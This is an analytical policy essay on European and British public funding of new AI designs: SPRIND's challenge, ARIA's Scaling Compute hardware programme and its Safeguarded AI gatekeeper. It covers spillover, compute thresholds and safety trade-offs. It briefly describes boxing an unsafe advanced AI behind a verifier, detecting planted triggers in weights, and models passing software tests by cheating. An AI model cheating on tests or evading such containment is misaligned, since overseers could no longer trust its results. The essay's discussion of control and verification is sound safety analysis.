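A tenfold gain on one measure need not be a tenfold gain in training efficiency. A method that lets a robot learn a movement from ten examples instead of a hundred makes it ten times as data-efficient, but may not help a language model at all. An energy saving carries over if it comes from doing less arithmetic, but probably not if it comes from a special sensor. Continual learning doesn't fit the months-gained formula because today's models don't do it, so there is no baseline to multiply by ten. It could still be worth more to a laboratory than a cheaper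 training run. It would also weaken developers' pre-release safety tests, because the model would keep changing after release.

The slides list four criteria for the jury: approach, implementation, team and economic viability. Approach is about the potential for "disruptive innovation", and economic viability includes the potential to attract further funding. None of the criteria concerns whether a design would be safer than a transformer, or what would happen if another laboratory copied it. One juror, Allison Duettmann, heads the Foresight Institute, which also funds AI safety research, so safety may well have come up.

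The application form, SPRIND's *Participate in the Challenge*, lists "safety/alignment" as one example of a frontier a team might work on, alongside model architecture and training methods. It has no question about misuse or accidents. Applicants had to describe "open research risks", meaning the parts of a project that might not work. They also had to declare certain criminal convictions and comply with sanctions on Russia. The binding conditions are in the call for submissions and the participation agreement, which could include a safety clause, so the absence of one from the form and the criteria shows only that applicants did not compete on it.

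The milestones also deserve attention because emergent phenomena can help a team advance. In the first stage, teams should show "a potential scaling dimension or new emergent phenomena", and in the second they should confirm or refute them. Emergent phenomena are abilities that appear in a larger model but were not seen in the smaller one. Safety researchers worry about them because tests on a small model cannot rule them out.

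The competition is also a poor way to preserve several kinds of AI. It narrows ten approaches to six and then three, and by the end the final three need clear scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with size) and industrial partners. These requirements favour the designs closest to what large companies already want. A design that was safe, unusual and hard to sell would probably be eliminated in February or October 2027.

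### Which approaches could help language models

SPRIND has published short descriptions of the approaches but not the number of teams following each one. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the ten teams. The other two are working in secret. The ranking below is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Approach | What a language model might gain | How direct the help would be |
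|---|---|---|
| A model trained on the weights of other networks | Cheaper training or a smaller model | Direct; SPRIND gives the efficiency of language models as the aim |
| Systems that adapt with every interaction | Learning on the job | Direct, if the method works on text |
| Automated scientific discovery | Faster AI research | Indirect, possibly large |
| World models for robots | Better planning and understanding of video | Partial |
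| AI for live streams of measurements | Cheaper handling of long inputs | Small, though state-space models are a precedent |
| Algorithms that invent industrial hardware | Very little, unless the hardware is chips | Small |

The first approach, presumably that of Weight Space Labs, treats trained networks as data. Each network is a long list of parameters, mostly weights, and anyone can download many thousands of these lists. A second network can learn which patterns recur in the good ones, much as a language model learns which words follow each other. It might then generate starting parameters for a new task, so that training begins close to the goal instead of from random numbers.

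One difficulty is that many different lists of weights describe the same network. Three neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the output, which gives six equivalent lists, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Size is another difficulty, since the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters. If a team solved these problems, the leading laboratories could apply the method to their own unpublished models, which are better examples than any the public can download, and might gain more from it than its inventors. A network that can read weights might also improve safety by recognising models with a hidden flaw or a planted trigger.

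The teams automating science face more competition. The leading laboratories already use their own models for this, and a start-up with €3 million for seven months is unlikely to outdo them in general. It might outdo them in a narrow subject such as materials, but the result would not help anyone build language models.

World models learn to predict what will happen next in an environment, including the effects of the system's own actions. A robot needs one to predict that a glass will fall if it lets go. Language model developers might use the same methods to train agents, but robotics mainly lacks data about movement, and a method that makes up for that shortage may not help with text.

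Time series rank low in the table, but a surprise there has the best precedent. State-space models handled long sequences of pixels well while they were still weak on text, and some large commercial models now contain them. Processing a year of sensor measurements efficiently is much the same problem as processing a long document.

### How results could reach other laboratories

Publication is the quickest route for spillover, and it is how linear attention and the delta rule ended up in other people's products. It is most likely in the first stage. SPRIND's examples of evidence include preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review, and contributions to open-source software. These are only examples, so a confidential technical report would presumably also be accepted. But a new company has good reasons to publish something because it needs staff and investors, and it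 would be publishing when it has the least computing power to exploit the idea.

SPRIND expects second-stage teams to have identified technical secrets, which are methods that give a laboratory an advantage for as long as competitors don't know them, and to be building their own datasets. It expects finalists to have put several of these secrets to use.

The intellectual property rules encourage this. According to SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026), the teams keep the rights to their results, and before publishing anything they must check whether they can protect it and file for protection if necessary. But patents do little to prevent spillover. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, which makes the idea public, and Google's patent on the transformer's attention mechanism has not kept other companies from building transformers.

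Teams may also sell their results, unless public-interest or security concerns prevent it, and the buyer takes over their obligations to SPRIND. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the EU, the European Free Trade Association, Israel or Britain by the time it gets the money, but it is less clear whether that would stop a later sale to an American company. Google bought the ImageNet winners' company within months of their success, and a promising SPRIND team would be an obvious target for a similar acquisition.

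If a team fails to exploit its results commercially, the agency can make it license them to others on fair terms for up to three years after the agreement ends. This is sensible industrial policy because the public has paid for the work. It also means an idea may pass from a start-up that could not afford to develop it to a company that can.

Capabilities also spread through investors, though more slowly. SPRIND encourages private investment at every stage, and finalists must have a data room, a set of confidential documents that investors examine before buying shares. Investors usually promise not to pass on what they read, but they still learn that something works, and some of them will own parts of other AI companies. A rival who hears that a particular kind of design gives a tenfold gain knows which kind of design to pursue.

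Knowledge can also spread when people change jobs. A typical team has three to five members, according to the *Call for applications* from Cyber Valley, a German AI research network that helped advertise the competition. Suppose each member of a five-person team has a 10% chance per year of leaving for a larger laboratory. The chance that at least one has left after two years is 65%, and in a company of 30, at the same rate, it is almost certain. Contracts can stop former employees from taking code, but they will still remember which experiments failed. So far the movement has been in the other direction, with founders leaving the large laboratories for these teams and bringing their knowledge with them.

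### What secrecy does to safety research

Secrecy is the sensible choice for a European government that wants to catch up, because publishing a gain helps the leaders at least as much as it helps that government.

Secrecy also reduces spillover, but less than it seems to, because a tenfold gain that leaks in 2029 is still a tenfold gain. The delay helps only if rivals would have found an equivalent by then, or if the dangerous systems already exist. Both are plausible when the field moves this fast, but neither makes the secret design itself safer.

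Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from studying a design. ARC Prize and others could examine how the Hierarchical Reasoning Model worked because its code was public. Only the team can do this for a secret design, and it has to finish a prototype within nine months. SPRIND expects users to test finalists' applications through ordinary interfaces, so outsiders could see a system's answers but not how it works. Funding different designs as a hedge depends on knowing that they fail in different ways, and nobody can check that for a design they cannot inspect.

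SPRIND may be able to fill part of this gap. On request, a team must grant it a non-exclusive right to use the results, and since March 2026 the agreements have stated that SPRIND may also research them for its own use. It can require teams to deposit copies to preserve access if a company goes bankrupt. Each stage's final report must describe the usable results, whether or not the law can protect them. SPRIND could use these rights to test a design in confidence before deciding whether the team should advance. So far it has rarely used them, and it says it has developed or bought results from its competitions only where they were open-source. Whether "own use" would cover tests by outside specialists depends on the agreement.

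The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, by contrast, asks for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, according to the European Commission, and suggests a mixture of experts, a design that leading developers already use. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for a year. Applicants must commit to open science, compliance with the EU's AI Act and broad access to the models, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Scaling up a known design will probably teach leading developers little, but the programme could give many more people a powerful model. SPRIND's challenge could do more to advance the frontier, but less to widen access.

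### Who else is paying

SPRIND's announcement mentions three European companies that had raised over $2.7 billion in total in the preceding months, nearly twenty times the budget of the whole Challenge. AMI Labs in Paris, which Yann LeCun founded to build world models, raised over $1 billion. Ineffable Intelligence in London, founded by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion. Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, raised $650 million. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, says in the announcement that these companies disprove the idea that Europe cannot raise such sums, but that Europe needs thirty of them.

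These rounds reduce SPRIND's counterfactual impact, which makes its funding less important but also lessens the concern about spillover. Private investors are already spending far more than SPRIND on alternatives to language models. World models in particular would go ahead without Germany. IO+ reports that analysts at Dealroom, a data company, saw investment in that area accelerating.

The think tank CFG takes a different view in discussing another European plan, the Frontier AI Initiative. It argues that profit-oriented laboratories have less incentive to try novel research, which leaves room for public money. This argument has some merit. Investors gave those sums to some of the best-known people in the field, and half of the $3.4 billion that Dealroom counted as investment in novel AI went to Mistral, a French company whose general-purpose model competes with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.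 A five-person spinout from St. Gallen cannot expect the same treatment from investors. If such teams would have found no other money, SPRIND deserves more credit for whatever they discover and more blame if it spreads.

China is another possible source of the same discoveries. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, by William Hannas and colleagues (CSET, 2025), describes a state-driven plan that funds both language models and other routes to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. They warn that Western companies have concentrated on language models and may have little to fall back on if these disappoint, and they recommend that the US government support alternatives. Chinese companies were also among the first to use Gated DeltaNet in large models, which they released openly, so the leading laboratories could study the design without SPRIND's help.

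Historically, a tenfold gain has come about once every six years. If SPRIND's money is about 5% of the total when added to the three private rounds, its chance of producing such a gain in two years is roughly estimated at a little under 2%. That is generous, since the total leaves out universities, China and everything the large companies spend on research. If there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have found the result in time, and half of the gain survives on a logarithmic scale, advanced AI arrives about 16 hours sooner on average. If SPRIND's jury is good enough to raise the chance of success to 10%, with an 80% chance that nobody else would have found the result and the full gain surviving, advanced AI arrives about three weeks sooner on average.

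If 1,000 people work on AI safety at a steady pace, losing three weeks would mean losing 57 researcher-years. At €150,000 per person per year, a tenth of the Challenge's budget would pay for about 80. These numbers are also illustrative, but SPRIND could apparently offset even the higher estimate with a modest part of its spending.

The €1 billion rounds could make the effect larger. If public money and SPRIND's introductions attract €3 billion that would otherwise have gone to property or shares in car makers, the programme's share of research on new designs would rise a great deal. If the money would have gone to other AI companies, the share would change little. The money would not arrive before autumn 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn put the median date for superintelligence at about the same time, in an extrapolation they called naive.

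### The case for European laboratories

SPRIND's *Your Challenge* argues that Europe's industry, hospitals, public administration and security services are coming to rely on AI that American and Chinese companies control. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* adds that "Frontier AI encodes values and power" and that Europe gives both away if it relies on models built elsewhere. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a product, and a foreign government can tell it to do either. This concern doesn't require a belief in superintelligence, because a hospital that plans its work around any AI system has reason to care who controls it, just as it has reason to care about its electricity supply.

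SPRIND prefers new designs because it accepts that a European laboratory with a European budget would lose a race to build larger transformers. Jano Costard, who heads its competitions, says that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. If that is right, a government that wants independence and has €125 million to spend has few options other than funding an unfashionable idea.

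A safety argument also supports the Challenge, though SPRIND doesn't make it. A country with its own advanced laboratories has people who understand such systems and can test foreign ones, and its regulators can set conditions without fearing that the supplier will leave. A European system with an unusual design might also keep working if somebody found a serious flaw in transformers. Counting only the hours or weeks by which the Challenge might speed up AI leaves out these benefits, which could easily outweigh the harm in the lower estimate.

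The programme's weak point is that it may not deliver independence. Winners in 2028 would hope to raise about as much as AMI Labs and Ineffable had already raised by mid-2026. SPRIND allows them to train on American cloud services if these are the best option, and they will need very large investors. Otterbach wants European majorities among their shareholders, but a company short of money cannot always choose its investors. Governments can also pursue independence by other means. Experts consulted by the European Commission considered both how to build European models and how to strengthen Europe's ability to access, choose and control any frontier model. For many purposes, a public agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would be some months behind the frontier.

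A publicly funded laboratory could have an advantage over a private one because it can take longer to release its work. CFG values its proposed initiative partly because it would shelter researchers from the pressure to "release or perish". SPRIND's teams have that shelter for two years at most, with a review every seven to nine months. After that, each winner has to raise a billion euros from investors, who will want a product in return.

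## Britain's ARIA: cheaper AI hardware and safer AI design from one funder

SPRIND wants its winners to become large companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that Parliament created to seek technological breakthroughs, mainly aims to show that a technology is possible and let others build on it. The aims of two of its programmes are in tension. Scaling Compute has nearly £100 million to make AI hardware more than a thousand times cheaper. Safeguarded AI has £59 million to develop systems whose behaviour people can check against a mathematical model of the world.

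Both programmes' published theses state that an ARIA programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If ARIA's directors meet this standard, the counterfactual factor in the estimation formula is high, and the agency cannot play down the spillover from a success by arguing that someone else would have achieved it anyway.

### Arithmetic with resistors

Scaling Compute mainly changes the hardware that models run on, though some of its teams also need new training methods. For frontier AI, cheaper hardware has much the same effect as more efficient algorithms. A chip that does ten times as much useful work per pound lets the same budget pay for a training run ten times as large.

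Neural networks mostly compute long sums of products, and a digital chip switches many transistors for each multiplication. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, the programme's director, Bramhavar (2023), explains how a simple circuit could do the same work. The current through a resistor equals the voltage times the conductance (how easily current flows), and currents that meet in a wire add up. If a circuit applies 2 volts to a resistor with a conductance of 4, and 3 volts to one with a conductance of 1, the currents are 8 and 3, so the shared wire carries 11, which is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1. If the conductances represent the network's parameters, the chip also doesn't have to fetch them from a separate memory. Some researchers project that such methods could make this operation more than a thousand times as efficient, but heat and uneven manufacturing disturb the currents and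 limit precision.

Other circuits settle into an answer rather than calculating it, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Engineers can build them so that their lowest-energy state is the solution to a problem. Training a neural network also means searching for a low point in its errors, so some teams hope to train networks on such circuits.

Bramhavar chose to focus on training because most AI hardware research already dealt with inference (running finished models) and because training governs what AI can do. This makes the programme unusually direct about its effect on capabilities. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) introduced 12 projects, which fall roughly into five groups.

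| Approach | Project leaders | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise arithmetic | Fractile; Cornell University | Multiply inside the memory, or train on analogue circuits of low precision |
| Circuits that settle into an answer | Normal Computing; Rain AI (two projects); KU Leuven | Use coupled oscillators, resistor networks or simple switches that seek a low-energy state |
| Randomness | King's College London; Signaloid | Use random signals or probability distributions in the calculation itself |
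| Moving data | Alphawave Semi; University of Oxford | Connect chips by light, or redesign the network between them |
| Simulation | Imec; a group from Imperial, Edinburgh and Cambridge | Predict the speed, power use and price of a whole system before anyone builds it |

ARIA favoured circuits that existing factories can make in large numbers, and passed over what it called excellent proposals on new memory materials, optical computing and algorithm design. That choice makes a successful result easier for industry, including the leading AI laboratories, to adopt.

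### From single components to whole racks

By September 2026 the programme's emphasis had moved from new components to complete systems. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes the thousandfold target as a cut in the cost of running AI, whereas the 2024 announcement described it as a cut in the cost of training. *Scaling Compute* also explains why a component that performs well in the laboratory may perform worse in a server rack, where it needs memory, networking, software, power and cooling.

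Suppose multiplication accounts for 60% of the cost of a training run, and the rest, mostly moving data, for 40%. Making multiplication a thousand times cheaper would make the whole run only 2.5 times cheaper, because the other 40% of the cost would remain. To reach the target, ARIA's teams would have to improve nearly every part of the system at once.

Commercial hardware also keeps improving, and by early 2025 ARIA was describing its goals as "moving targets". It looked for a team to track the commercial baseline continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a chip ten times as good as the best of 2024 would be only 3.5 times as good as the best of 2028.

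ARIA has committed £50 million to the Scaling Inference Lab, an open testbed that the non-profit CommonAI runs. The Lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months and compare it with commercial systems on real workloads. Its first cluster spreads the layers of a model over cheap or older graphics chips, which work like stations on an assembly line. The second gives different kinds of chips the work that suits each, and the third tests switches that route light. In June 2026 the government's AI Hardware Plan added at least £20 million.

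The September update gives no performance figures for any of the 12 projects. The Lab's first clusters mostly rearrange existing technology, which large companies also have strong reasons to do. Its early gains will therefore probably be modest, and others would probably have found them soon anyway.

A full success, by contrast, would bring a thousandfold gain, equal to about 26 months of progress with algorithms and computing power together improving 25-fold a year. If the programme has a 1% chance of achieving this in time, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have done so, the expected effect is about four days. Both chances are guesses. Factories and software also take years to adapt, so many of the benefits could arrive too late.

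### What a thousandfold price cut would do

The harm from cheaper hardware may depend more on who gets powerful AI than on when it arrives. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects, wider access and higher performance, and both would be very large at this scale. Suppose, as a round number, that £1 now buys 10¹⁸ operations of training.

| Budget for one training run | Operations it buys now | Operations after a thousandfold price cut |
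|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| £1 million | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| £10,000 | 10²² | 10²⁵ |

A group with £100,000 could then afford a training run that costs £100 million today. A developer with £100 million would still have a hundred times as much computation as one with £1 million, and would reach 10²⁹ operations first.

Ordinary progress has the same two effects, but more slowly. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, the cost of a given ability falls 3.9-fold a year and a thousandfold in about five years. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can reproduce the leader's present ability in about 3.4 years. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this interval the critical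 period, when governments can prepare defences. A sudden thousandfold price cut would eliminate it.

The leaders might use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues warn that this works only where defence is feasible. A very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model designed.

A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) gives reason to doubt that the leaders would stay so far ahead. In its researchers' projections, each extra dollar spent on computation improves AI models less, so "meek" models with modest budgets gradually approach the best ones. If this is right, ARIA's hardware would speed up the frontier by less than the 26-month figure above suggests, but dangerous abilities would spread more widely because smaller developers would be close behind.

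### Rules that count computation

Many rules for advanced AI rely on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the prices assumed above, reaching that threshold costs £10 million. After a thousandfold price cut, it would cost £10,000, and a regulator that now supervises a few companies could have to supervise thousands of small firms, universities and hobbyists.

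Better algorithms cause the opposite problem because they can let a dangerous model fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, the EU would have to reduce its threshold to about 4 × 10²² within five years to keep catching the same ability. At the higher rate, it would have to make the same cut within 16 months. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through computing power would probably no longer be feasible.

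Some of ARIA's hardware would also make operations harder to count. A circuit that settles into an answer doesn't perform a definite number of them, so regulators would need an agreed way to convert its work into an equivalent number.

The move towards inference also creates a regulatory gap, because the existing thresholds impose no duties based on the computation a model uses when it runs, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). A developer can get more ability from a smaller model by letting it work longer on each problem. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on computation changed how difficult a task AI agents could solve. A much cheaper inference rack could therefore increase what existing models can do without triggering any rule. The Lab's first cluster might add to the problem if it succeeds, because a government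 that tracks only sales of the newest chips would miss large clusters of old ones.

### How a formal model of the world makes AI checkable

Safeguarded AI deals with the problem that AI systems produce software and plans faster than people can check them. Cheaper hardware would make this problem worse. The programme's original design had three main parts and applied the propose-and-check loop of theorem proving to physical systems such as power grids.

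- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system can behave, including the uncertainty.
- A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.
- A verifier is a small, trusted program that checks whether a proposed plan or controller meets the specification in every case the world model allows.

In a simple example, the level of a water tank must never rise above 100 centimetres. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 5 centimetres a minute, and a pump can remove 6. An AI system proposes running the pump whenever the level is above 90, and submits a certificate claiming that a level that starts at or below 95 will always stay at or below 95. The verifier has to check only two cases. From 90 or below, rain can raise the level to 95 at most in a minute. Between 90 and 95, the pump removes more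 than the rain adds, so the level falls. These two cases cover every possible sequence of rainfall, and the verifier doesn't need to know how the AI system found the rule.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a storm adds 8 centimetres a minute, the level can rise from 90 to 98, then 100, then 102, and the tank overflows even though the certificate is still mathematically valid. Writing a world model for a hospital or an electricity market is much harder, and no check would catch a mistake in it.

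ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), a call for proposals, describes how ordinary AI would help with this. Systems at or below human level would help experts write the model and the specification. A more advanced system, unsafe to use directly, would work in a secure box and produce controllers and their proofs. Only checked results would leave the box, and a simpler backup controller would take over when a check failed. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It planned to adapt existing frontier models, so the programme did not aim to replace the transformer.

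### ARIA changes its plans

ARIA set aside £18 million for one organisation to build the gatekeeper's machine-learning parts. It paid for up to five small teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and warned that it might choose none of them. It then abandoned the selection close to the application deadline, 1 October 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, explains that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had seen frontier models improve faster than he expected and thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon appear "by default".

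The agency had in effect re-estimated its counterfactual factor and found it too low. Few funders give up a grant of this size for that reason. It is also the right reason for avoiding spillover, because a grant that duplicates what companies are about to do adds little to safety and may still help them.

The £18 million went to the programme's other main part, a set of open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director. The programme will finish at the end of 2027.

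*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, also changes the programme's goal. The programme had hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers a timely consensus less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. Hardening ordinary software is useful even if no government restricts AI, so resilience is a sound second choice. But it does not prevent anyone from deploying a dangerous system without a gatekeeper.

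The cybersecurity work builds on an American military research programme that used proofs to secure software components, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Proofs on this scale used to take too much skilled labour for most uses. ARIA hopes that AI can supply the labour, and on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page it invites teams to write verified components in eight-week cycles while a separate red team tries to break each one.

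### Could the tools make ordinary models more capable?

Dalrymple expects frontier laboratories to use the toolkit to train their models and presents this as a benefit. Companies want hard new training tasks, and he expects proofs about firewalls or cryptographic software to be good ones. A model can sometimes pass software tests by cheating, but a proof has to cover every case. He argues that as models improve at proofs, the tools will also become more valuable for checking what those models produce.

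The planned infrastructure would be well suited to training AI models. Ammann wants a checker that runs many checks in parallel and sits close to the model, so that it can check each proposal quickly. A laboratory that rewards a model for accepted proofs needs the same kind of checker, and ARIA releases the tools under open licences by default.

Even so, the toolkit's effect on general ability is probably small. Laboratories already have Lean, and nobody has shown that training on proofs helps much outside mathematics and software. By the lower of the earlier estimates for theorem proving, a successful programme would bring advanced AI just under two days sooner. With a 20% chance that the toolkit succeeds, the expected speed-up is about nine hours.

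More reliable AI could have a larger indirect effect. Ammann wants organisations to use AI in work that now needs human oversight at every step, such as balancing an energy grid. If they do, AI companies will earn more and can train larger models. The safety gain also depends on people, because as AI systems take over the proofs, mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann's open questions include whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

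### Should safety research avoid making AI more capable?

Researchers disagree about how much capabilities spillover should count against work that makes AI safer. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method advances a specific safety goal, and then how much it raises general ability, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so improving detection by building a more accurate classifier makes the classifier no safer than it would have become anyway. A method that improves detection at the same accuracy raises safety relative to capability. They recommend methods that affect general ability as little as possible. Within truthfulness, they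 similarly consider honesty and well-judged confidence good targets for safety research, but more accurate knowledge mostly a gain in capability.

Some people who work on AI safety think that avoiding all such gains would be a mistake, because it would rule out many realistic methods in return for small delays. One rough estimate from this side is that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, progress would speed up by less than 1%. If advanced AI is three years away, it would arrive less than 11 days sooner.

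These critics prefer subtracting the harm from the benefit to comparing the two as a ratio. Suppose one project gives 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another with the same budget gives 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. A funder that rejects any capability gain would choose the first project. If *X* is the harm from one unit of capability, measured in units of safety, the second project is worth 10 − *X* and the first is worth 1, so the second is better when *X* is below 9.

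Supporters of the stricter rule accept that the net effect is what matters, but they don't trust researchers to estimate it, because competition and the wish to justify one's own work bias the estimates in favour of advancing capabilities. They cite training from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop and which, in their view, made ChatGPT arrive much sooner and drew billions into the field. Their opponents reply that the excitement about ChatGPT came from its free public release, and that Anthropic had already built a similar assistant and used it privately for research.

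ARIA's two programmes fare differently under these tests. Scaling Compute has no safety measure to report, and nobody presents it as safety research, so both sides would count its effect on capabilities as a harm. Cheaper computing would let universities study larger models, which might help safety research, but the leading laboratories would advance too. ARIA has to justify the programme by its other benefits, such as lower energy use, support for British industry and less dependence on the most advanced chip factories. It could also fund safety research to make up for the harm. With a four-day speed-up, 1,000 safety researchers would lose about 11 years of work between them. At £150,000 per researcher per year, replacing that work would cost about £1.6 million, less than 2% of the budget.

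Safeguarded AI's result on the Hendrycks and Mazeika test depends on how people use the toolkit. A company that uses it only to check a finished model's output makes the software safer without changing the model's general ability, but a laboratory that trains a model on it may raise that ability. The red team's results already measure safety. To measure the effect on general ability, ARIA could pay a university to run the comparison proposed earlier for Lean training, with the toolkit's tasks in place of Lean's.

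A nine-hour speed-up takes about one year of work in total from those 1,000 researchers, while £59 million would pay for nearly 400 years at the same salary. Even if only 1% of the money does as much for safety as ordinary safety research, the programme's benefit exceeds its harm.

### Pairing money with limits

A safer design can do well on both measurements and still lose to a more powerful, less safe one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes to address this by funding safer architectures and banning competing development. One international, highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Elsewhere, governments would prohibit training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold.

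Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, make them easier to understand and limit what they can do. They would build something more capable only after proving the current system safe. This would enforce differential technology development by law, whereas a grant programme has to rely on persuasion and price.

Hausenloy and colleagues also recognise that safer architectures can cause spillover. One way to make a system more predictable is to achieve the same ability with a smaller neural network. If the facility published such a method, companies could apply it to their largest networks and make them much more powerful. The facility would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries.

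Grants alone do not stop a laboratory from adopting the efficient part of a design without the safe part. MAGIC would stop it from using the efficient part in a large training run, as long as the ban held. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer systems cannot compete with opaque ones that get more computing power, and that little evidence yet supports the safer designs.

The MAGIC plan does not address whether governments would agree to it, which is its greatest weakness. Cheaper computing would also weaken it. At the prices assumed above, a run at the MAGIC ceiling costs about £1 million, and a thousandfold price cut would reduce that to £1,000. The plan would lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, but a treaty could not easily police runs that cost so little. Scaling Compute would therefore have been working against a MAGIC treaty if one had existed.

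ARIA's first plan for Safeguarded AI was a much milder version of the same pairing. ARIA would pay for the gatekeeper, and the agency hoped an international consensus would get developers to use it. ARIA no longer counts on a timely consensus, so the programme now depends almost entirely on the tools being good enough that people choose them.

### What a funder can require, and what it costs

Even without a treaty, a funder can set the terms of its own grants. SPRIND's selection criteria do not mention safety, whereas the cancelled £18 million grant had some of the strictest conditions of any programme considered so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for that grant, required a British non-profit organisation, a diverse board with the sole mission of serving humanity and society at large, and serious protection against leaks of model weights or "concrete algorithmic ideas".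 Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit.

| Condition | Where it applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure safety and general ability side by side | Most work on models | Computing time for matched tests; applicants may choose tests that favour them |
| Pay an independent team to attack the results | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity projects | Money, and less use where nobody can define an attack |
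| Protect methods against leaks | The cancelled £18 million grant | Few suitable hosts; outsiders cannot check the work |
| Require a non-profit with a fixed mission | The same grant | Slow legal work, and at least £3.6 million that applicants had to raise elsewhere |
| Review results before publication | The same grant; MAGIC | Delays, and fewer academics willing to apply |
| Publish a conversion into standard operations | Possible for Scaling Compute | A little engineering time |
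| Set money aside for safety research | Possible for Scaling Compute | Under 2% of the budget on the estimate above |

The strictest conditions take a lot of applicants' attention. In the June call, applicants could use up to 40 pages on questions about their organisation but only 10 on the technical plan. This would make sense for a method that could greatly increase the power of frontier models, but would be excessive for a better way of displaying proofs. A funder could begin with the measurements that take few resources and add secrecy only if they showed a large gain in general ability. The grant agreement would have to include this condition from the start, because a team cannot make its method secret after publishing it.

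Secrecy also conflicts with the reason for funding the toolkit. Companies and regulators will trust a proof checker only if outsiders can examine it, so ARIA has good reason to keep the checker open. It could still hold back the large collections of solved examples, which are more useful for training. That would hurt small security firms that want to train their own models, but the leading laboratories could probably generate similar examples within months.

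A funder can reserve the right to cancel a grant at little expense, but cancelling wastes applicants' work. ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant at about the time the proposals were due, after teams had spent months on them. It had budgeted £1 million for the preparatory stage, about 6% of the £18 million it could then spend elsewhere. If an agency does this often, good teams will stop applying unless it pays for their preparation, as ARIA did for some teams.
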